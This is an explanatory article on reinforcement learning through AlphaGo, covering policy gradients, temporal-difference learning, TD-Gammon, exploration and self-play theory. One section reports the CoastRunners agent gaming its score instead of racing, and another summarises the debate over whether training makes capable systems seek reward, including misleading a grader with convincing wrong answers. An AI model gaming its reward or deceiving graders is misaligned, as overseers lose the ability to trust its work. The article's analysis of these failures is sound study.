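# Reinforcement Learning and AlphaGo: How Reward and Self-Play Produced a Champion Go Program, and What That Says About Superintelligence

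## Go, computer players and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and gets a score, called the reward, for the result. The training procedure then makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. One of the best-known products of RL is AlphaGo, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by trial and error. DeepMind later built stronger versions without the human games, and people have argued ever since about whether these programs are evidence about machines that could outdo humans at nearly all mental work. Following that argument takes some knowledge of Go and a few terms.

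### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a stone, or a connected group of stones, by filling the last empty point next to it. Captured stones are removed from the board. Each player tries to gain territory, meaning points that their stones enclose and that the other player can no longer claim. The rules forbid certain repetitions, so that captures and recaptures cannot go on forever. When both players pass, they count the points each side holds. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation, set at 7.5 points under the rules AlphaGo played by. The half point makes a draw impossible. A win counts the same whatever the margin.

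### Why search and hand-written scores fell short

Go has no dice and no hidden cards, so in principle a computer could solve it by following every line of play to the end and reasoning backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. In practice there are too many lines to follow. If each turn offers *b* legal moves and a game lasts *d* turns, there are about *b* to the power *d* possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives *b* as about 250 and *d* as about 150 for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess, or roughly 10^360 games of Go and 10^124 of chess.

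Many move orders lead to the same position, so there are fewer distinct positions than sequences of moves, but still far too many for a computer to check them all. The computer scientist Aske Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives estimates of 10^170 positions for Go and 10^47 for chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions per second. At that speed, checking every chess position once would take about 10^31 years, and checking every Go position would take about 10^154 years.

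Exhaustive search therefore fails in both games, and size alone does not explain why a chess champion lost to a machine nineteen years before Lee did. Chess programs stop looking ahead at some depth and apply an evaluation function, a formula that scores the resulting position. This suits chess because counting each side's pieces, weighted by importance, already gives a useful estimate of who is ahead, and counting the available moves improves it.

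Go has no such shortcut. All stones are alike, strong players seldom capture many, and a stone can affect the far side of the board long after a player places it. Whether a group of stones encloses territory or is about to die may depend on moves that nobody has made yet. According to Plaat, nobody found a rule of thumb that could work out territory efficiently enough for a program to use during play. Programs struggled even on 9 by 9 boards, where there is far less to search, which suggests that evaluating positions was a bigger obstacle than the size of the board. In 2002 the computer Go researcher Martin Müller predicted that nobody would ever find a simple yet reasonable evaluation function for Go. Read strictly, his prediction may still hold, because the evaluation function AlphaGo used was complex.

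Go programs that copied the chess design stayed weak. One of them, GNU Go, ranked at 5 kyu on KGS, an online Go server. Kyu ranks count down from beginner to 1 kyu as a player improves. Amateur dan ranks then count up from 1, and professionals have a separate, higher dan scale. Programs became much stronger after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead. Its early form judged a position by playing many fast simulated games from it to the end, instead of using a scoring formula. By 2015, the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS, and the open-source program Pachi had reached 2 dan.

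That is strong amateur play, but well below professional level. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap means the stronger side should win 79% of games. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, and Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional of modest rank, was rated 2,908. Taken literally, those ratings mean Fan would win more than 99 games in 100. The comparison is rough, because the programs had only five seconds per move and the ratings connect them to Fan only through AlphaGo, which played both. Still, it is consistent with what many experts thought at the time, which was that a program that could beat professionals was at least ten years off.

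### The terms, in one position

Suppose a game has reached its fortieth move without a capture, and it is Black's turn. A program is playing Black.

The program is the *agent*, which chooses the moves. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on but does not directly control, including the opponent's replies. The *state* is the situation the agent faces: the forty stones and their positions, whose turn it is, and as much of the recent history as the rule against repetition requires. An *action* is a legal move. Black has about 320 here, since 321 points are empty and Black may also pass.

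The *reward* is the number that scores what the agent did. AlphaGo's designers set it to zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Go is a zero-sum game because one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. The reward gives no extra credit for large territories, captures or elegant shapes, so a program can give up twenty points to make a narrow win safer without reducing its reward.

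A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. At move 41, a policy might put 0.4 on extending along the right side, 0.25 on a move in the upper left corner, and spread the rest over the other points. A good policy puts most of its probability on good moves.

The *value* of a state is the expected reward if play continues from it under a given policy. This is written *v*(*s*) = E[*z* | *s*, *p*], the average final result *z* when play starts from state *s* and both sides choose their moves by policy *p*. If Black would win 70 games out of 100 from a position, its value for Black is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The value also depends on who is playing. Beginners playing Black may usually win from a position where professionals playing Black usually lose. With perfect play on both sides, every position would have a value of either +1 or −1, so a value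 like 0.4 describes how imperfect players fare from there.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. A move in the middle of the game, such as move 41, earns a reward of zero whether it is brilliant or disastrous. Its quality shows only in the value of the position it leads to, so a program that estimates value well can judge a move without playing out the game. The evaluation function in chess programs did the same job, but people largely designed it by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned to estimate value through training.

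In a small game like noughts and crosses, a program can keep its policy and its values in a table with one entry per position. Go has 10^170 positions, too many for a table, and most positions in a new game will never have come up in training. AlphaGo's designers used neural networks instead. A neural network is a formula with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, which points hold black or white stones, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and puts out other numbers, such as a probability for each move. To adjust the weights, the training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would bring the output closer to the target. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats the process many times. Because every position runs through the same weights, an adjustment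 made after one position also changes the output for similar positions, including ones that have never occurred.

### Labels and rewards

Training can adjust a network's weights towards one of two different goals. In supervised learning, the trainer has examples with known right answers, called labels. For Go, an example might be a position from a game between strong amateurs, and the label would be the move that the player chose. If the network gave that move a probability of 10%, the trainer knows to adjust the weights to raise that probability.

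A reward contains no such answer. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, compares it in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to a film critic's verdict. A critic can dislike a film without a definite idea of what a better one would have looked like, and can even judge it by its effect on other viewers without having seen it. Similarly, the −1 at the end of a lost game of Go scores how the agent did without showing what it should have done or which move lost the game, if a single move did.

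Reward therefore provides much less information than labels do. A record of a 150-move game gives a supervised learner 150 labels, but it gives a learner that has only the reward a single result. However, a network that learns to predict human moves also learns to predict human mistakes, because it is trained to match the players rather than to win. The reward measures winning directly, and it can favour a move that no human would have played.

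The drawback of that freedom is that a reward can only score what the system actually tried, whereas a label for the right move helps even if the system would never have found that move itself. Barto likens this to natural selection, which also needs a supply of variants to select from. A learner that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never discover a better one. AlphaGo's designers partly avoided this problem by training it first with labels and then with reward, so that its trial and error started from already sensible play.

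### From cats to a general formulation

The idea of learning by reward is older than computers. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats learn in the 1890s. His law of effect, in its 1911 wording, held that responses that bring an animal satisfaction become more firmly tied to the situation, and so "more likely to recur" there, while those that bring discomfort become less so. This is close to the definition of RL, which uses a number in place of satisfaction.

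Alan Turing sketched a machine along these lines in 1948. When it had no settled action for a situation, it would choose one at random and record the choice provisionally. A "pain" signal would cancel all provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal would make them permanent. Turing did not take the design much further. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a reward-driven network on a digital computer, and Marvin Minsky described an analogue version in a doctoral thesis. The most successful early system was Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which scored positions with a formula that would now be called a value function. The program played against itself and adjusted the formula so that its score for the current position came closer to the score it found by looking several moves ahead.

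The subject then nearly disappeared. Barto partly blames confusion over terms, because he thinks many researchers believed they were studying trial and error when their systems were doing supervised learning, which corrects errors against known answers. The revival began in the late 1970s with an odd hypothesis from the physiologist Harry Klopf that single neurons act as hedonists, each working to get more of something like pleasure and less of something like pain. Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, to evaluate the idea, and Richard Sutton soon joined as a graduate student.

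Sutton went on to develop temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward by comparing it with the system's own later prediction, without waiting for the final result. This refined Samuel's method for checkers. By the end of the 1980s, Sutton, Barto and others had combined this work with mathematics from control engineering that already dealt with states, actions and values. In their formulation, an agent passes through a series of states, chooses an action in each, receives numerical rewards, and has to find a policy that maximizes its total reward over the long run. The formulation no longer involves neurons, cats or pleasure, and it is abstract enough to cover both Go and balancing a pole on a cart, one of Sutton and Barto's early test problems.

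### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Although the formulation is general, the programs that people built with it were specialists. AlphaGo could only play Go, just as Deep Blue could only play chess, and researchers call such systems narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work. This definition is approximate because the term has no agreed test and, as Plaat points out, very few humans are equally good at everything. Superintelligence would be AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all mental work, so a program that only plays one game would not qualify, however far it surpasses human players.

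People look to board games for evidence about superintelligence because they hope that what they learn from a game will apply more widely. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is quick and convenient to study, in the hope that its genetics will carry over to other species. Go took over this role from chess after Deep Blue's win. But success at a game can mislead. Plaat warns that people who see a machine do something that only a very clever human could do tend to assume it would do well elsewhere too, because a clever human would.

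The case for taking Go seriously rests more on AlphaGo's training method than on the program itself. Deep Blue relied on an evaluation function that its builders had crafted for chess. Silver and colleagues stressed that AlphaGo's networks were trained "purely through general-purpose supervised and reinforcement learning methods", and they hoped that the same combination of learning and search would reach human level in other fields that had looked intractable. But Go is also well suited to this method, because its rules are exact, a computer can easily play millions of games, and the winner is never in doubt. Most human work has none of these properties. What AlphaGo's mastery of one game shows about systems that could do nearly everything therefore depends on how much of its success came from the method and how much from the game.

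## How a reward changes what a system does

A reward is a number that a training program uses to update a network's weights. The program can adjust the policy directly, so that moves played before good results become more likely. It can also train the network to estimate the value of positions, and the agent can then choose moves that lead to high estimates. AlphaGo's designers used both methods.

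### Adjusting the policy

The simplest rule for adjusting a policy is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out for networks that choose their outputs partly by chance. The network plays a whole game, drawing each move at random according to the probabilities in its policy. The game ends with a result *z*, which in Go is +1 or −1. Then, for every move *a* that the network played in a position *s*, the training program changes each weight *w* by

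Δ*w* = *α* × *z* × ∂ ln *p*(*a* | *s*) / ∂*w*

The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, measures how fast the logarithm of the move's probability rises as *w* increases. Its sign therefore gives the direction to shift the weight to make that move more likely. The step size *α* is a small positive number, so a single game doesn't change the policy much. The updates make the moves played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Silver and colleagues applied this rule to a network that had already learned to imitate human players.

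Suppose a position has only two moves, A and B, and the policy has one weight for each, called its preference. The softmax formula turns preferences into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their total. If both preferences are zero, each move has a probability of 0.5. The gradient for the played move's preference is 1 minus that move's probability, and the gradient for the other preference is the negative of the other move's probability. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a win, winning after move A raises A's preference by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lowers B's by the same amount. This raises A's probability to about 0.525. A loss, with a reward of −1, would have lowered it to about 0.475.

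A short derivation shows why such small changes add up to better play. For a single decision, the expected reward is *J* = Σ *p*(*a*) *r*(*a*), where *r*(*a*) is the average result after move *a* and the sum runs over all moves. Changing a weight alters the probabilities, so

∂*J*/∂*w* = Σ *r*(*a*) × ∂*p*(*a*)/∂*w*

The training program can't compute this sum, because it includes moves that the network did not play, and nobody knows how those would have turned out. But multiplying and dividing each term by *p*(*a*) leaves the sum unchanged, and ∂*p*(*a*)/∂*w* divided by *p*(*a*) is the same as ∂ ln *p*(*a*)/∂*w*. So

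∂*J*/∂*w* = Σ *p*(*a*) × *r*(*a*) × ∂ ln *p*(*a*)/∂*w*

Each move now counts in proportion to how often the network plays it, so the sum is an average over the network's own play. Each game provides one sample. A single sample may point the wrong way, but the average change in the weights follows the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Williams proved this for single decisions and for sequences of decisions that end in one reward. The training program needs no information about the opponent or how the result came about.

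The division by *p*(*a*) also corrects for how often the network plays each move. Suppose it plays A 90% of the time and wins 60% of those games, and plays B 10% of the time and wins 80% of those. In 100 games, A wins 54 and loses 36, a surplus of 18, while B wins 8 and loses 2, a surplus of 6. If every result counted equally, the worse move would gain more. But under REINFORCE with a step size of 0.1, a win after A raises A's preference by 0.01, while a win after B raises B's by 0.09, because B was less likely. A's surplus therefore adds 0.18 to its preference and B's adds 0.54, so the policy shifts towards B.

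The proof covers only the average change, and only small steps reliably improve the policy. The rule can also get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be better. Williams had no general proof of where such learning ends up, and simulations suggested a small chance that it would settle on a clearly worse choice.

### Baselines and credit assignment

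A program that already wins 90% of its games has an average result of 0.8. Another win provides little new information, but plain REINFORCE gives it as much weight as a surprising one. Replacing *z* with *z* − *b* corrects this, where *b* is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average result. In the example with two equally likely moves, a baseline of 0.8 shrinks the effect of a win from 1 to 0.2, so a win raises A's probability only to about 0.505. A loss now counts as −1.8 and lowers the probability to about 0.455. If A wins exactly 90% of the time, these changes cancel out on average, as they should for a move that is no better than usual.

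The baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, as long as it doesn't depend on the move chosen. The probabilities of all moves must sum to 1, so any push that is the same for every move cancels out. Sutton and Barto point out that even a baseline of 1,000 would leave the average change correct, but individual changes would vary wildly. A good baseline reduces that variation, so the policy needs fewer games to improve.

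The baseline can also affect what the system ends up learning. Suppose A always earns a reward of 2 and B always earns 1. Without a baseline, playing B makes B more likely, because its reward is positive. An early run of Bs can push A's probability so low that the system hardly ever tries A again. With a baseline of 1.5, playing B lowers B's probability and playing A raises A's, so either play shifts the system toward A.

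Sutton and Barto measured how a learned baseline affects the speed of REINFORCE in a toy problem. An agent has to cross a corridor of three squares and gets a reward of −1 for each step. The controls are reversed in the middle square, and the agent can't tell the squares apart. An agent that chooses right 95% of the time needs about 44 steps on average. The best policy is to choose right with a probability of about 0.59, which takes 11.6 steps on average. Plain REINFORCE approached this policy slowly, but with a learned baseline it could use a learning rate sixteen times larger and learned much faster.

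In a game with many positions, a single average is a crude baseline, because some positions are nearly won and others nearly lost. Estimating the value of each position works better. A win then counts for much more from a nearly lost position than from a nearly won one.

A harder problem is credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve credit for a result. The winner of a 150-move game makes about 75 of the moves, and REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for each by the same *z*. If move 41 was a blunder that the opponent failed to punish, the win still makes the system more likely to repeat it. Williams called the method especially slow in long sequences because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the system's actions.

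Only averaging over many games separates good moves from bad ones. Good moves appear somewhat more often in won games and blunders somewhat more often in lost ones, so the small adjustments after each game gradually make good moves more likely and blunders less likely. Suppose a mistake reduces the chance of winning from 52% to 50%. It would take about 5,000 games with the mistake and 5,000 without it for the difference in results to be twice the typical variation due to chance. A neural network doesn't need thousands of games from the same position, because it also learns from similar ones. But it still needs many games, so the method suits tasks that a computer can repeat quickly and cheaply.

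### Learning to predict the result

A value function makes it possible to evaluate a single move without the final result, but the training program must first learn the function's estimates from rewards alone.

The direct method is to wait for the final result and shift the estimate for each position part of the way towards it:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α* [*z* − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the current estimate of the position's value, and the arrow means that the expression on the right replaces it. Temporal-difference learning instead uses the estimate for the next position, *s*′, together with any reward *r* received on the way:

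*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α* [*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. Suppose a position's estimate is 0.1, the next position's estimate is 0.5, there is no reward in between, and the step size is 0.1. The first position's new estimate is 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.14.

If the player later blunders and loses, the direct method lowers the same estimate to 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.01, even though the mistake came after the position being estimated. Temporal-difference learning raises the estimate, because the position led to one that experience had shown to be promising.

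Sutton and Barto compared the methods on a small random walk. A marker starts on the middle of five squares and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. The reward is 1 if it leaves on the right and 0 if it leaves on the left. The correct values are therefore known exactly, and they range from 1/6 for the leftmost square to 5/6 for the rightmost. Both methods started with an estimate of 0.5 for every square and learned from up to 100 walks. On average over 100 runs, the temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to the correct values.

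Temporal-difference learning is usually faster in practice, but when Sutton and Barto wrote, no one had proved that it is faster in general. Proofs show that it reaches the correct values for a fixed policy when a table stores a separate estimate for each state and the step size shrinks suitably. Neural networks lack such a general guarantee. The method also learns what Sutton and Barto call "a guess from a guess", so part of any error in the estimate of 0.5 passes to the earlier position.

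Value estimates can change behaviour in two ways. An agent can choose the move that leads to the position with the highest estimate. Alternatively, the temporal-difference error can replace *z* in the REINFORCE rule. Researchers call this arrangement actor–critic, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function that scores its moves. If the estimate falls from 0.4 to −0.1 after a blunder and the opponent's reply, the error is −0.5, and the training program makes the blunder less likely straight away instead of rewarding it for the eventual win. This makes credit assignment much faster, but the credit is only as accurate as the estimates.

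### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Samuel's checkers program shows what can go wrong when a program learns its estimates only from its other estimates. Samuel completed a first learning version in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in 1956. One version stored positions along with the scores that searching ahead had produced for them. When a stored position came up again at the edge of a search, the program could use the old score and in effect look further ahead. Another version adjusted its scoring formula to match the results of looking ahead.

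Samuel's checkers program had no reward for winning. Samuel gave a large, fixed weight to the piece advantage, how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. A piece advantage usually goes with winning, but this weight did not tie the program's scores for positions firmly to actual results. A formula that gave every position the same score would have been perfectly consistent but useless, as Samuel recognized. During long sessions of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to set its largest adjustable weight back to zero to get it improving again. Sutton and Barto suggest that the program may have drifted towards scores that agreed with each other but had little to do with winning.

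Even so, the program learned to play better than average. Good amateurs called it "tricky but beatable". It was strong in the middle of the game but weak at the start and the end. A 1967 version, which searched more efficiently and learned extensively from recorded games, played much better but still below master level.

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, got much further with backgammon in the 1990s. Backgammon players race their pieces around a board according to dice rolls, and can block or send back the opponent's pieces. There are about 20 ways to play a typical roll, and about 400 continuations to consider at each step after counting the opponent's possible rolls and replies, so searching far ahead is impractical.

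Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, used a neural network to estimate the probability of winning from a position. The reward was zero until a win, and temporal-difference learning adjusted the network after every move. The program played both sides and chose the move with the highest estimate. Because the network's weights started random, the first games could last hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After a few dozen games, its play improved rapidly.

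The first version of TD-Gammon trained on about 300,000 games against itself and then matched the best existing backgammon programs. One of these was Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and received specially designed descriptions of the position. The first TD-Gammon used neither, although Tesauro encoded the board sensibly, with separate inputs for a lone piece that the opponent could hit and for a point that two pieces made safe.

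Later versions added the specialized descriptions and looked further ahead. Their results against strong human players, shown below, are in points because one game of backgammon can be worth several.

| Version | Training games | Turns considered when choosing a move | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.0 | 300,000 | 1 | Level with the best other programs |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 | 13 points behind after 51 games against experts |
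| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 | 7 points behind after 38 games against grandmasters |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 | 1 point behind after 40 games against an expert |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 | 6 points ahead after 20 games against an expert |

The rows differ in more than their training games, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. The matches were also short for a game with dice. Tesauro's later analysis of individual decisions is better evidence. In that analysis, version 3.1 had a large advantage over top humans in moving pieces and a slight edge in deciding when to double the stakes. Leading players also adopted some of the program's unconventional opening moves.

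TD-Gammon is the clearest precedent for how AlphaGo's successors learned without human games. The dice probably helped it learn, because they kept taking the program into positions it would not otherwise have reached, even though it always chose the move it rated best.

### When trial and error finds nothing, or the wrong thing

In a game without dice, a learner may need to vary its own behaviour. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and move A wins 60% of the time while move B wins 50%. A system tries each once, and A loses while B wins. If the system always repeats the move with the better average so far, it will play B forever and never gather the evidence that A is better, because B's average will settle near zero and never fall to A's −1.

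A simple fix is to choose at random in, say, one game out of ten. The system then keeps trying A and eventually discovers its advantage, but it also keeps playing inferior moves long after it has learned which moves are better. Another method adds a bonus to actions the system has seldom tried and shrinks it as evidence accumulates. REINFORCE explores by drawing moves at random from its policy, so it explores less as the policy concentrates on a few moves. Williams reported that one variant did especially well on some tasks by adding a reward for keeping the probabilities spread out.

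Every such method must balance exploration, which gathers information, against exploitation, which uses it. In principle, a computer could work out the ideal balance by considering every possible sequence of actions and rewards. But even with only two actions, two possible rewards and 1,000 steps, there are 2^2000 sequences, so practical systems rely on approximations.

Exploration is not enough if success is too rare. Suppose a system has to open a lock with a ten-digit code, and its reward is 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise. A random code has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Until the system finds the right code, *z* is zero, so REINFORCE changes nothing, however many wrong codes it tries. Researchers call this the problem of sparse rewards. Go avoids it because every finished game has a winner, so the system always gets a reward, though only at the end of the game.

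An obvious remedy is to add rewards for steps along the way, but Sutton and Barto warn that a system may then collect those rewards and never reach the goal. They prefer to keep the reward unchanged and give the value function a good initial guess. Another option is shaping, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed for training animals. The trainer starts with a version of the task that the learner can already sometimes do and makes it harder in stages. A system can also start by imitating an expert, as AlphaGo did.

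A different failure occurs when rewards are plentiful but measure the wrong thing. Samuel's piece advantage was a proxy, a quantity used in place of the real goal because the two usually rise and fall together. This mostly worked in checkers. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a case where a proxy failed. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the agent was rewarded for its score, which the game gives for hitting targets along the route.

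The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The learning rule worked correctly. It made high-scoring behaviour more likely, and circling in the lagoon scored higher than racing. More training or a better algorithm would not have helped, because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. A reward for winning at Go is much harder to get wrong, since the rules define exactly what a win is.

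Proxies can still be useful. Sutton and Barto compare them to the sense of taste. Animals can't directly measure how nutritious most foods are, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes, which usually leads them to suitable food. A learner with limited time and information may likewise do better at the designer's real goal if it pursues something easier to measure. But the proxy may stop leading to that goal if circumstances change, or the learner may find a way to satisfy the proxy without achieving the goal.

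### Being shaped by reward and seeking it

The fact that rewards produced a behaviour, such as the boat's, does not show that the system has reward as its goal. In REINFORCE, the training program uses *z* to change the weights after the game. A Go network receives the position as its input, not *z*, and needs no representation of the reward. After training, it can keep playing the same way with no reward.

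Alex Turner, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), built a broader argument on this point in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE. Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processes led to that action, and those would probably concern trash and bins. If the AI later learns what the button does, it won't necessarily try to seize it. Pressing the button would bring reward and so strengthen button-pressing, but the AI has a motive to press it only if it already cares about reward or about something else that pressing would achieve.

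This fits how exploration works, because a learning rule can't reinforce an action the system never takes. But a system that can reason about its situation might work out the action without having tried it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection in a reply to Turner's post. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to do the task. Training favours policies that get more reward, so Christiano would expect it to select reward-seeking policies over time.

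The two policies earn the same reward as long as doing the task is the only way to get it, but they behave differently when the reward contains errors. Suppose a human grader gives high marks to a convincing but wrong answer. A system that aims for high marks will give that answer, and training will reinforce its behaviour while penalizing a system that aims for the truth. Christiano's argument is strongest for capable systems with imperfect rewards, and it has little force for a Go network that receives only board positions. How often training produces reward-seeking is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test language models for it.

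Systems that choose actions by their estimated value complicate the distinction. TD-Gammon picked the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, and since winning earned it reward, one could fairly say that it aimed at predicted reward. But it only made predictions about backgammon positions. It had no way to consider changing its training program or the reward that program recorded, so for TD-Gammon, aiming at reward just meant trying to win.

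## How self-play supplies opponents and training games

TD-Gammon played both sides of its 1.5 million training games, so it always had an opponent. Researchers call this self-play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself.

In self-play, the current program plays a batch of games against itself or an earlier copy. A scoring routine applies the rules to each final position to determine who won. The training program then uses the results to change the weights, for example with REINFORCE. The updated program plays the next batch, so if the update helped, it faces a stronger opponent.

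Self-play can produce as many games as computing time allows, whereas the supply of human game records is fixed. No person has to judge the results, but scoring them requires suitable rules. Human players can stop before they have settled every boundary, and the usual scoring rules are not well defined for such positions. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore scored the training games of AlphaGo Zero, a later version, under Tromp–Taylor rules.

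Self-play also supplies an opponent at a useful level, because a copy of the program is always its equal. On the Elo scale, a program's chance of winning is *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*αd*)), where *d* is its rating advantage and *α* is a constant. A small gain in strength raises this chance at the rate *αP*(1 − *P*). This rate is 0.25*α* against an equal opponent, but only 0.0099*α*, about 25 times less, against one that the program already beats 99% of the time. Improvements hardly change the results against the weaker opponent, so the program has little to learn from. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make this argument for self-play over training against a fixed opponent in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

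### A target that stays fixed

A program that only ever plays itself could end up good at beating itself and nothing else. In two-player zero-sum games there is a reason to hope for more, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write the first player's payoffs in a table *A*, with a row for each of its strategies and a column for each of its opponent's. If the players choose at random with probabilities *p* and *q*, the first player's expected payoff is *p*ᵀ*Aq*. The minimax theorem states that

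max over *p* of min over *q* of *p*ᵀ*Aq* = min over *q* of max over *p* of *p*ᵀ*Aq*

If *v* is this common number, the first player has a strategy that averages at least *v* against every opponent, and the second has one that never lets the first average more than *v*. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the game is the same for both players, *v* is zero, so a player using the equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to anyone. Black and White have different prospects in Go, but a match is the same for both players if they take each colour equally often.

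The equilibrium depends only on the rules, so a program can approach it without ever playing a human and still be safe against humans. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. But a safe strategy doesn't necessarily win by as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

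### Chasing the latest opponent

Not every form of self-play reaches the target. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns the best reply to its latest version will repeat the same three strategies. If version 1 plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors, and version 4 plays rock again. Progress would look perfect if it were measured only by whether each version beats the one before it.

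Self-play of this kind assumes that a version that beats the latest one also beats all earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each player has a rating and the result between two players depends only on the difference between their ratings. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player's losses to some opponents cancel out its wins against others. They proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or hide information, because any predictable choice then has a counter.

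Go has neither feature, and AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. This is evidence that the transitive part dominated within the range of play that its training covered, but it does not rule out cycles among imperfect Go programs.

### Replying to the average

In 1951 George Brown proposed a method called fictitious play, in which each player makes the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, let *r*, *p* and *s* be the number of times the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. Against that record, each move would have scored:

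- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

The player picks the move with the highest score. If both players follow this rule, start with rock, and switch only when another move has a strictly higher score, they will always make the same move as each other, and they will repeat each move for longer and longer runs.

| Run | Move | Rounds in run | Total rock, paper, scissors | Score of the move that takes over |
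|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Scissors | 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 |
| 4 | Rock | 9 | 10, 3, 6 | 4 |
| 5 | Paper | 12 | 10, 15, 6 | 5 |

The pattern continues because the three scores always sum to zero. From the second run on, run *n* begins with its move at a score of *n* − 1 and the previous move at *n* − 2, so the remaining move is at −(2*n* − 3). The remaining move beats the current move, so it gains a point every round. After 3*n* − 3 rounds, its score reaches *n* and it replaces the current move.

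After *n* runs, the total number of rounds *t* is therefore 1 + 3*n*(*n* − 1)/2, or about 1.5*n*², and the highest score is *n*. The three scores sum to zero, so none can be below −2*n*. Each score is the difference between two of the counts, so no two counts differ by more than 2*n*, and no two shares differ by more than 2*n*/*t*, or about 4/(3*n*). This bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so each move's share approaches one third. After 100 runs, or 14,851 rounds, the shares are within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

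Averaging the circling versions would also have given one third each, but only because the game is symmetric. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The program that replies to its latest version still cycles evenly through the three moves, so an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point per round on average. Fictitious play approaches the correct mixture, as Julia Robinson showed in 1951 by proving that its averages converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

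Convergence can be slow. In the example, an opponent who knew the average strategy could gain *n*/*t* per round. This gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in all such games. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this, even for games in which ties between best replies play no role. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then proved that the hundredfold increase in rounds can be replaced by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. In one of the paper's games, with 20 actions per player, the factor is about 10,000.

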